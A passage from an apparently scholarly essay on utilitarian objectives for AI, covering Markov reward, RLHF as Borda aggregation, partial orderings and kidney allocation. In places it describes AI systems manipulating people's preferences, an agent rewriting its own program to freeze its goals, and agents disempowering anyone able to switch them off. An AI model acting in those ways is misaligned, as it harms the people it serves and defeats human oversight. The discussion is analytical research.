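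Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, look at preferences instead. They let models made by Anthropic explore four virtual rooms of letters, which contained the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism, and then attached costs and rewards to the choices. The models' stated preferences generally matched their choices, though more closely for some models than others. Such trade-offs might show how much a model would give up for its favourite topic, but they provide no unit for comparing one model with another. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they have measured welfare.

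### When a reward can express a goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the agent better at accumulating reward. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that this makes the agent a hedonistic act utilitarian, with reward in place of pleasure. The comparison fits the part of Bentham's calculation that concerns one person, because the agent adds up its own rewards over time, but it does not fit the part that adds across people. A designer could set the reward equal to everyone's total wellbeing, but would need to know that total first.

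Researchers usually assume that the reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the agent's current situation and action, not on what it did earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that no such reward can express some simple tasks. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Another is to take different actions in two situations.

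Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, and we want it to leave the light on in exactly one of them. Let the reward be *a* for "on" and *b* for "off" in the left room, and *c* for "on" and *d* for "off" in the right room. The two acceptable routines earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* on each round trip. The two unacceptable ones, with both lights on or both off, earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable routines can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting the second room's reward doesn't help. The robot needs to remember what it did in the last room, and then a reward of 1 for doing the opposite is enough.

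Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable routines in small environments, and in nearly every kind of environment they tried, some sets had no Markov reward. They also found a fast algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over finite histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth one about time, and a version of the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then

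u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between their utilities by γ(t), whatever the histories are. If an evening at a concert is worth 10, dinner is worth 6, and γ is 0.9 for a train journey, taking the train first shrinks the gap from 4 to 3.6. Because γ(t) is never negative, adding a first step cannot reverse a preference. The light-switching task breaks this rule, since the better choice in the right room is the opposite of the left light's setting.

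Goals with a hard limit break the independence axiom. Suppose a delivery firm wants as much profit as possible, provided that it expects no more than one accident a year:

| Plan | Expected accidents | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| Even chance of A or closing down | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Even chance of B or closing down | 1 | 5 |

The firm prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But the last two gambles are both within the limit, so it prefers the last one, which has the higher profit. This reversal violates independence.

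The completeness axiom excludes anyone with gaps in their preferences, such as Ella with her two careers. Designers accept this restriction, often without noticing, when they write a reward function. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives conditions for three other kinds of task, including tasks that depend on what the agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to the start. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argues that open-ended evolution involves a different kind of goal-directed behaviour.

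*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) raises the question of what a reward of 7 means. Bowling and colleagues' theorem partly answers it by fixing an agent's rewards except for their unit, so 7 is seven times as much as 1 for the same agent. The zero point matters because adding a positive constant to every reward favours longer histories, just as adding one to everyone's wellbeing favours larger populations. The theorem doesn't provide a way to compare one agent's 7 with another's.

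### Discounted rewards and unbounded utilities

Reinforcement learners usually discount future rewards by a constant factor below 1. If the factor is 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and one unit now outweighs 23,000 units a thousand steps away. This discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite, but a utilitarian who cares equally about all times can't accept it as a measure of what is good.

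Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't require such discounting. If γ is 1 for every step, then under the fifth axiom it doesn't matter which of two equally likely histories an extra step delays, even if one history is much better than the other. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) makes the related point that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the standard ones.

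When rewards are weighted equally and the agent never stops, Bowling and colleagues apply a form of the overtaking criterion to expected running totals. This criterion leaves some pairs unranked, so a goal can rank all finite histories and still not settle a choice between endless ones. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an undiscounted example in which no plan is best, much like the version of Demski's button that is always worth more if pressed a day later.

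*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that expected utility can be infinite or undefined even if every possible future has a finite utility. The proof concerns an agent that gives some probability to every environment a program could produce, with probabilities that don't shrink too fast as the programs get longer. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives, is computable and has no upper limit.

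A 14-character Python program can print 9^(9^9), a number with more than 369 million digits. If each extra character makes a program 256 times less likely, this one has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10³³. A slightly longer program could search for a series of perceptions with at least that much utility and show it to the agent. That program would be far less likely, but its utility would still be vastly greater than the odds against it.

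De Blanc's proof generalizes this. The largest number that any of the first n programs can print grows so fast that no computable function stays above it. The odds against the environments grow at a computable rate, so utility exceeds them in infinitely many environments, each of which adds at least 1 to the expected utility of any plan. The sum is infinite, or undefined if utility also has no lower limit, so the agent cannot use it to choose between plans.

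De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments or have an uncomputable utility function. Its utility could also depend on the world instead of its own perceptions, as a utilitarian's would, but he thinks a similar argument might still apply. The simplest solution is to limit utility. Discounting does this, since rewards of at most 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 at each step, never add up to more than 100.

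A limit on utility conflicts with adding up wellbeing, though. Suppose a total of T counts as T/(T + 1,000), which never reaches 1. Raising T from 0 to 1,000 adds 0.5, but raising it from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000 adds only about 0.000001. The same gain to the same people would matter half a million times less because others were already well off. A utilitarian who wants each person's wellbeing to count equally, however many others there are, needs another way to answer de Blanc.

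### Satisfying preferences by changing them

In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that human values are too numerous and varied to compress into a simple utility function, and that leaving out even one could be disastrous if a very powerful AI pursued the rest. Preference utilitarianism seems to avoid this difficulty, since a short formula can refer to whatever people want, however complicated their wants are. But in May 2007 a member of an online forum for utilitarians asked whether changing people's preferences wouldn't be much easier than changing the universe.

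Suppose a town's residents want a clean river. Cleaning it would satisfy their present preferences to 0.7 out of 1. An AI could instead persuade them to like the river as it is, which would satisfy their new preferences completely but their present ones only to 0.2. An agent that counts whatever preferences people end up with will choose to persuade them. It might even replace the residents with people who are easier to please. Oesterheld's formula has this fault because it adds up the welfare of whichever structures the history contains.

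In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai considers counting only the people who exist when the agent decides. The agent then has no reason to create easily pleased people, but its goal will change as people are born and die. An agent that can foresee this and rewrite its own program will serve its present goal better by permanently limiting the people it counts to those alive today. Everyone born later would then count only as far as today's people cared about them, which few utilitarians would accept.

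Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) details a repair of this kind. The agent first learns a model of the world, including the people in it. To evaluate a possible future, it lets each modelled person, with their present values, explore a simulation of that future and rate it from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings. Because the set of raters and their values are fixed, the agent can't raise the average by altering people's values or creating new people.

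Hibbard admits that adding different people's ratings has no rigorous basis, but like relative utilitarians, he appeals to the idea of one person, one vote. He also sets the discount factor close to 1 so that long-term effects count. He thinks keeping a utility function that no longer fits people's values is riskier than letting it evolve. But if the agent regularly relearns people's values, Dai's problem returns, because an agent that judges everything by today's values has a reason to stop those values from changing.

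Later work suggests there may be no simple fix. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models situations where an AI's actions affect what people want, and compares eight definitions of serving those people well. Each definition either encourages influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious.

Systems short of superintelligence also pose this danger. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns what a user wants could gradually steer those wants in commercially or politically useful directions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that models become about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training a model on whether it convinced people makes it even more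 persuasive.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. This would prevent the most drastic manipulation, but the limit depends on the choice of baseline. A system that taught the woman who had no wish to read would change her preferences a great deal, perhaps more than one that made the townspeople content with a dirty river. *Constructive Alignment* treats changes that leave people worse off as the most serious. Identifying these requires a measure of wellbeing that doesn't simply follow whatever preferences people have at the time.

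## Learning the objective from human comparisons

Developers of language models rarely write down a utility function for a model to maximise. Instead, they ask people which of two answers is better, fit a score to those choices, and train the model to give answers that score highly. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading laboratories use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like a utilitarian total, the score combines many people's judgements into one number per answer, but it is not a measure of total utility.

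### From choices to a score

An annotator sees a request and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who described it in 1952, gives each answer a score. If A's score exceeds B's by d, the model assumes that the annotator picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 5 gives it over 99%. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, a neural network called a reward model produces the scores, so developers can also score answers nobody has compared. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (June 2026) point out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around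 one shared judgement.

Annotators sometimes disagree because their interests differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off, so they prefer other advice to information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose answer A gives tips on writing essays, answer B explains the grant, and 60% of annotators choose A. The best-fitting score for A is then higher than the score for B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

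The developer next trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(s × score),

where s sets how hard the training pushes. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained one gives A 60% of the time when s is 1, and 98% of the time when s is 10. A modest majority among the annotators can therefore decide nearly every answer that users see.

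### Why the score is a Borda count

With more than two answers, if there are unlimited comparisons and each answer can have any score, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda scores, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen rival.

The proof starts from the fact that raising an answer's score raises the share of comparisons the model predicts it will win. If the predicted share were below the actual share, raising the score a little would improve the fit, and if it were above, lowering the score a little would. So at the best fit, the two shares are equal for every answer. All answers face the same pool of rivals, so an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted share, and therefore a higher actual share. Halpern and colleagues trace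 the equality to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what it means for annotators who disagree.

A Borda score depends on how many people prefer an answer but not on how much they prefer it. Suppose the 60% who chose the essay tips prefer them by 1 unit, while the other 40% prefer the grant information by 10, because without it they can't see how to afford college. If everyone gets 0 from the answer they like less, average utility is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the essay tips and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the grant information. The fitted score still ranks the essay tips higher, and would even if the 40% cared a thousand times as much. Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with asking people to rate answers numerically. Fitting scores to the ratings by ordinary least squares would recover the average utilities if the ratings were utilities in a common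 unit.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers replace the annotators' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting. The fitted scores then rank answers by how many others they beat in majority votes, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win.

### Copies of the same answer

Borda's rule escapes Arrow's theorem by violating independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose a user asks what to cook. Annotators prefer curry to soup 60% of the time, soup to salad 65% of the time, and are evenly split between curry and salad. Now add a second salad that differs only in its dressing, with annotators evenly split between the two salads.

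| | Borda score with one salad | With two salads |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 55% | 53% |
| Soup | 52.5% | 57% |
| Each salad | 42.5% | 45% |

Soup overtakes curry although nobody's preferences have changed, because soup does well against salad and is now compared with more salads. This matters for language models because the candidate answers usually come from a model, which may produce a dozen paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another.

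*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard fitting has this defect and offers a repair. The repair weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so two nearly identical salads split the weight of one. It works if annotators' choices change only gradually as answers change, and it requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two answers are.

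A reward model can even break the Pareto principle. The Borda result assumes that each score can move freely, but a neural network computes all of them from the same parameters. To take an extreme case, if the score depended only on length, a model fitted to many comparisons in which people preferred the longer answer would also score the longer answer higher in a pair where everybody preferred the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features can also reverse a unanimous preference, and they cite a 2026 extension to richer reward models.

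### What mistakes reveal

In the college example, everyone always picks the answer they prefer. Real annotators make mistakes, probably more often when they care less. Suppose each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities in place of the shared scores. The 60% who prefer A by 1 unit then pick it 73% of the time, and those who prefer B by 10 units almost never pick A. A wins only 0.6 × 73%, or 44%, of the comparisons, so B gets the higher score, as a utilitarian would want.

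But if all the annotators were twice as decisive, so that each unit counted double in the formula, the majority would pick A 88% of the time, and A would again come out ahead, with 53% of all comparisons. More reliable annotators can therefore make the result worse by a utilitarian standard.

Mistakes can't reveal everything, because choices hardly change once a preference is strong. Consider three populations:

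| | Share of comparisons A wins | B's lead in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A by 1.6, 40% prefer B by 10 | 50% | 3 |
| 60% prefer A by 1.6, 40% prefer B by 20 | 50% | 7 |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |

No method can distinguish the populations from these percentages alone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility can be lost as a result. They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1 and that the chance of picking A over B is the Bradley–Terry probability for β times the difference in utility. A larger β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, someone who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one more than 99% of the time. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

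| Method | Distortion with no penalty for drifting | Distortion when the model must stay near the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per annotator | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

These bounds describe large β, but the exact lower limit on any method's distortion is already about 2.5 when β is 5. This means that in the worst case, even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average utility. If the answers in each compared pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion in the last column has no upper limit.

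Both assumptions help limit the loss. If utilities had no upper bound, a few people could have so much at stake that ignoring them would lose nearly all the achievable utility. If annotators never made mistakes, the worst-case loss would grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible answers, and a language model has a practically endless number of possible answers.

Nash learning, the method with the best guarantee, doesn't use a score. It trains a model so that annotators would not prefer any rival model's answers to its own more than half the time. When the majority's preferences form a cycle, as Ann, Ben and Cara's did over three policies, the model varies its answer among them instead of arbitrarily picking one. But if there are only two answers and 60% choose the essay tips, Nash learning without the penalty gives the essay tips every time. Its guarantee limits the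 worst-case loss but doesn't make the method utilitarian.

Gölz and colleagues use the same β for every annotator, which gives them a common unit of utility. One unit is the difference in utility at which any annotator picks the better answer with a certain probability. This unit closely resembles Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase in pleasure, and it has the same weakness, since a tired annotator who clicks carelessly may still have a lot at stake.

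### Richer answers from annotators

Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly divided between two passionate camps. If people see the same pair twice, indifferent people will often contradict themselves, unless they remember their first answer, while people in the passionate camps will stick to their choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. A developer could then maximise the sum of utilities or any other social welfare function. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can give similarly complete information.

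Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't help a developer who still fits one score to all of them. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower limit of about β/2 still applies to RLHF and Nash learning however many comparisons each person makes, because neither method uses information about which comparisons came from the same person.

The time people take to choose also provides information about their preferences. In a common psychological model, evidence for one answer or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold, and it builds up faster when the preference is stronger. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues use this model in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) to recover the annotator population's average preference without knowing who made which choice. Standard datasets don't yet record response times, though recording them would be easy.

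The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If Ben waits for more evidence than Ann before he answers, his preferences will look weaker than hers. So here too the common unit comes from an assumption about how people choose.

### Choosing among effects on people

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate utility function for each person. It describes every option by a list of features and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. A model's *impact* is the average effect of its choices on each feature, compared with choosing by coin toss.

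Suppose a food charity has one delivery to make and two possible recipients, one of whom is 2 points needier but 3 points farther away. Compared with tossing a coin, always choosing the needier recipient has an average impact of +1 on need and −1.5 on nearness, because the coin would choose that recipient half the time. If Ann gives need a weight of 6 and nearness a weight of 2, her welfare is 6 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If Ben's weights are 1 and 2, his welfare is 1 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −2. The total is 1, so a utilitarian charity should always choose the needier recipient.

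Because welfare is a weighted sum of impacts, finding the model with the highest total is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve easily. Limits on harm are also simple to add. If Ben may lose at most 0.5, the charity should choose the needier recipient 62.5% of the time, and the total falls to 0.25.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show what RLHF does in these terms. If the training questions resemble the ones that the model later faces, and it answers with the fitted probabilities, its impact is the same as if it picked a random annotator for each question and copied their choice. They tested the version in which everyone is equally likely to be picked and nobody makes mistakes, on four sets of real choices:

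| Choices about | Average share who side with the majority | Welfare lost compared with the utilitarian optimum | Accuracy of the fitted utilities on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 83% | 16% | 88% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 80% | 26% | 75% |
| Who gets donated food | 76% | 31% | 80% |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 71% | 42% | 60% |

People mostly agreed on which features should count in favour of a patient or food recipient, but differed over how much. For trolley problems and chatbot answers, they disagreed about whether features should count for or against an option. The trolley figure is the least reliable because the fitted utilities predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance.

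Some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers ended up worse off than under a coin toss, even with the model that maximised total welfare. Setting a floor on everyone's welfare prevented this but lowered the average. Most of the drop came from accommodating a small number of people whose preferences could be met only by greatly reducing everyone else's welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding utilities by citing Harsanyi's theorem, which does not determine how many of Ann's units are worth one of Ben's. They estimate each person's weights from their own choices, so someone who chooses more consistently gets larger weights. Ann's weights of 6 and 2 may be larger than Ben's only because she made fewer mistakes.

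The usual alternative is to give everyone's weights the same total. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this with 26 people who compared possible results of a transplant system, such as years of life gained and deaths on the waiting list. They scaled each person's weights to add up to 1, then averaged them across people. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained and 0.04 for the distance that hearts travel. In a simulation using data from 2019, a policy trained on the averaged weights achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, while current American policy achieved 66%.

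Like relative utilitarianism, scaling removes differences in how much each person cares overall, and this can change the decision. Ann's scaled weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and Ben's are 0.33 and 0.67. With these weights, choosing the needier recipient gives Ann 0.38 and Ben −0.67. The total is negative, so the charity should choose the nearer one.

These totals are also hard to call welfare because the people who answered the kidney questions were not the patients. Their utilities measure how well an allocation matches their opinions about who should live, and Harsanyi left preferences about other people out of the social total. A utilitarian would want to add up how much the patients benefit from the kidneys. The survey answers could still show how the public would like to weigh patients' interests, but that is closer to a vote than to a measure of welfare.

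### Whether to maximise the sum

The best argument for a utilitarian objective is a case like the Pell Grant, in which a minority has much more at stake than the majority. If annotators split 60 to 40, the grant information has the higher total utility whenever each person in the minority has more than one and a half times as much at stake as each person in the majority. We can see without an exact unit of utility that being unable to afford college is worse than missing a few essay tips.

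Other rules have advantages when the stakes are less obvious. Borda's rule tends to choose answers that most people find acceptable and no group strongly dislikes. This is attractive for a product that millions of people share, though critics say it rewards blandness. Nash's rule, which multiplies utilities, also works against answers that divide people, because a given total utility yields the largest product when everyone gets an equal share.

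A rule that counts strength of preference also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when annotators' choices reflect the strength of their reported preferences, anyone can gain under RLHF by overstating theirs, and the more they exaggerate, the more they gain. If people instead vote on each question, and a vote for one side can never help the other, nobody gains by lying. Letting a randomly chosen annotator decide each question is one such rule. It can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care a great deal, but it didn't in any of the four datasets.

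Maximising total utility can also conflict with helping everyone. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an assistant that draws up a shortlist for users who sometimes misjudge what they want. The assistant that maximises users' total utility never randomises its ranking, but in some cases only an assistant that does randomise leaves every type of user better off than if they chose alone.

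All these rules count only the people whose preferences developers collect. If just 5% of the annotators needed the Pell Grant, even a perfect sum of the annotators' utilities would rank the essay tips first, by 0.95 to 0.5, no matter how many of the chatbot's users needed the grant.

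## Objectives that leave some comparisons open

The score that a reward model produces ranks every pair of answers, including pairs that the annotators could not rank. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines should not rank everything in this way when lives are at stake. His argument has three steps:

1. Theorems like Arrhenius's show that no complete ordering of populations fits all of certain strong moral judgements.
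2. A machine that maximises a function has a complete ordering.
3. So a machine that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not maximise a function.

He has in mind autonomous weapons, tools that help courts decide whom to jail, systems that allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests, and future AI systems that act without their designers' input.

### Testing the argument

The first step is right, but completeness does not cause the conflict. As with populations A to D, a partial ordering helps only if we also weaken some of the four conditions. Weakening them is an improvement for someone who feels torn about them, but not for someone who is sure they are true.

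The theorems also concern populations of different sizes. When the same people exist whatever happens, ranking outcomes by total wellbeing satisfies all four conditions, so a designer could say that a machine choosing between two patients will never face the problem. Eckersley replies that small decisions already contain the same tensions, since a system that divides up a medical budget trades length of life against quality of life and fertility. That reply is fair if the budget includes fertility treatment. For two existing patients, he has to rely on his conjecture that similar theorems hold for other competing goods, such as wellbeing, freedom and fairness.

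The second step is true by definition, and it also holds for more sophisticated functions. Suppose a designer tries to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by adding 1,000 times the average wellbeing to the total. A hundred people at level 80 then score 8,000 + 80,000 = 88,000, and 10,000 people at level 3 score only 33,000. But 100,000 people at level 3 score 303,000, because the total outweighs the average as the population grows. A function learned from human feedback has the same problem, since it still ranks everything.

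One reply to the third step is that we should give up one of the judgements. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for instance, defends the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley answers that people are too uncertain, and too far from political agreement, for anyone to build one such choice into a machine now. This is a good reason for caution in deploying machines, but it doesn't show that Huemer is wrong. Leaving a comparison open isn't neutral either, since Huemer would say the machine has failed to recognise the better outcome.

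### Why one gap is not enough

Eckersley's first alternative is to give the machine a partial ordering. He proves that leaving a single comparison open never breaks a cycle. Take three outcomes P, Q and R, and three judgements:

- Q is better than P.
- R is better than Q.
- P is better than R.

Suppose we keep the first two judgements and leave only P and R unranked. R is better than Q, and Q is better than P, so by transitivity R is better than P, which contradicts the supposition that they are unranked. The same thing happens whichever judgement we leave open, because the other two together imply a ranking of its outcomes. So we must leave at least two open. Two are enough here, since we can keep the judgement that Q is better than P and leave R unranked against both P and Q.

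The proof works the same way for longer cycles. But each condition in population ethics covers infinitely many populations, so a machine that left two conditions open might leave far more than two comparisons open.

His second alternative is a probability distribution over complete orderings, which might give a 70% probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ordering breaks at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be 1/3 or more. For a cycle of n judgements, at least one must be 1/n or more.

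The machine can reach this limit by giving a probability of 1/3 to each of three orderings, from best to worst: R, Q, P; P, R, Q; and Q, P, R. Each judgement is then true with probability 2/3. But if the machine always picks the outcome that is more likely to be the better of two, it will choose R over Q, Q over P, and P over R, which is a cycle like the one in the majority votes of Ann, Ben and Cara.

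### One kidney and two patients

A machine with unranked options still needs a rule for what to do. Eckersley lists several possible rules, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and says that none is ideal.

Suppose a hospital has one kidney to offer. Fay would gain 15 years of life from it and has waited 1 year. Gus would gain 9 years and has waited 6. The hospital's system ranks one patient above another only if the first would gain more years and has waited longer, so it ranks neither Fay nor Gus above the other.

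Doing nothing is a sensible rule for a weapon whose objective doesn't settle whether to fire. It is the worst option for a system choosing which of two patients gets a kidney, because the kidney deteriorates and nobody benefits.

Searching could find Hana, who would gain 16 years and has waited seven, and so ranks above both. It could also take so long that the kidney is no longer usable. The system needs a way to decide when to stop, but a partial ordering may not rank searching for another hour against offering the kidney now.

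Choosing at random is quick and gives both patients a chance. If the draw includes only options that no other option beats, a single draw can't pick a clearly inferior one. But over a series of choices, the system could lose out as Ella did with her careers, unless it keeps track of the options it has turned down.

Treating the two patients as equally good, another of Eckersley's rules, differs from leaving them unranked. One more year of life for Fay would break a tie, but it would leave unranked options unranked, just as a small rise in Ella's salary does.

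Asking a surgeon helps if the surgeon knows something the system doesn't, such as that Gus has an infection. It helps less if the surgeon is undecided too. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people 15 choices each of this kind and let them answer "flip a coin". Participants chose that answer 275 times out of 930.

The people who asked for a coin flip didn't all see the patients as equal. In a second group, who had to pick someone, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient. Splitting the first group's coin votes evenly gives that patient only 77%, a statistically significant difference. Some people who ask for a coin flip probably lean one way but would rather not be the one who decides. Other people find a way to decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants settled hard kidney cases by relying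 on one prominent feature, such as years of life gained, and others added up points for each patient.

For Fay and Gus, the best rule is probably for the system to ask the surgeon while there is time, and to draw lots if the surgeon can't decide either.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, designed a system that asks only when its uncertainty could change the decision. In the United States, coordinators offer a dead donor's kidney to patients in order of priority. Nearly 30% of these kidneys never reach a patient, often because finding someone to accept them takes too long, so coordinators sometimes skip down the list. The system estimates the probability p that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping to the list has an expected loss of 1 − p, and skipping has an expected loss of βp. Here β is how bad it is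 to bypass people needlessly, on a scale where risking a kidney going unused counts as 1.

If β is 0.5, skipping is better when p is below 2/3. Two simple models each give a range for p. The system decides if at least one range lies entirely on one side of 2/3 and the other doesn't lie entirely on the opposite side. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it decided 93.5% of cases and deferred the rest to a more complex model, which stood in for a human reviewer.

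This system handles uncertainty about facts, with the value of β fixed in advance. Suppose instead that people agree only that β is between 0.5 and 1, and that p is known to be exactly 0.6. Keeping to the list gives a loss of 0.4. Skipping gives a loss of 0.3 if β is 0.5 and 0.6 if β is 1. The two options are unranked, and more data about kidneys will not rank them, because the disagreement is about β.

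### When the machine does not know the right function

Another approach assumes that a correct utility function exists and that the machine is unsure what it is. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the same reward function determines how well a person and a machine do, but only the person knows it. The machine therefore has a reason to watch what the person does and ask questions.

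Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.6 to the view that only years gained matter and 0.4 to the view that only waiting time matters. If the better choice of patient under each view has a value of 1 and the other has 0, offering the kidney to Fay has an expected value of 0.6, and offering it to Gus has 0.4. Asking someone who knows the right view guarantees a value of 1, minus whatever is lost through the delay. So if the delay would lose less than 0.4, the system should ask. Otherwise, it should choose Fay.

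The system now treats asking as an ordinary option with a penalty, and it always has an answer. But its expected values give a complete ordering of its options, so Eckersley's argument applies to it as well. The numbers also depend on a common unit for the two views. If a year of waiting matters twice as much on the second view as this scale assumes, Gus scores 0.8 and should get the kidney. The council had the same problem with Ann and Ben, except that it was comparing people instead of moral views. Eckersley's own probabilities avoid this problem because they measure only how likely one outcome is to be better, not how much better it is, but for the same reason they can't be averaged into expected values.

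The designs also differ in what a machine can learn by asking a person to compare options. If the machine is unsure of a true function, the design assumes that the question has an answer, but a machine with a partial ordering may learn only that the person can't rank the options either.

Eckersley conjectures that uncertainty about objectives would make powerful agents safer. In his view, an agent certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while an uncertain agent won't unless others probably threaten a wide range of its possible objectives. That exception may cover most cases, because anyone who can switch an agent off threatens nearly everything it might want to achieve.

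### Whether language models have utility functions

Developers train language models with scores, but it doesn't follow that the trained models maximise anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function describes the models' choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then made 23 models choose between pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome x a bell curve of utilities with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

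Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

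Mazeika and colleagues also worked out exchange rates between lives. They report that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted the utility of N lives to a curve of the form a ln N + b, on which going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Even a model that fitted this curve perfectly would therefore have a utility function without being a utilitarian.

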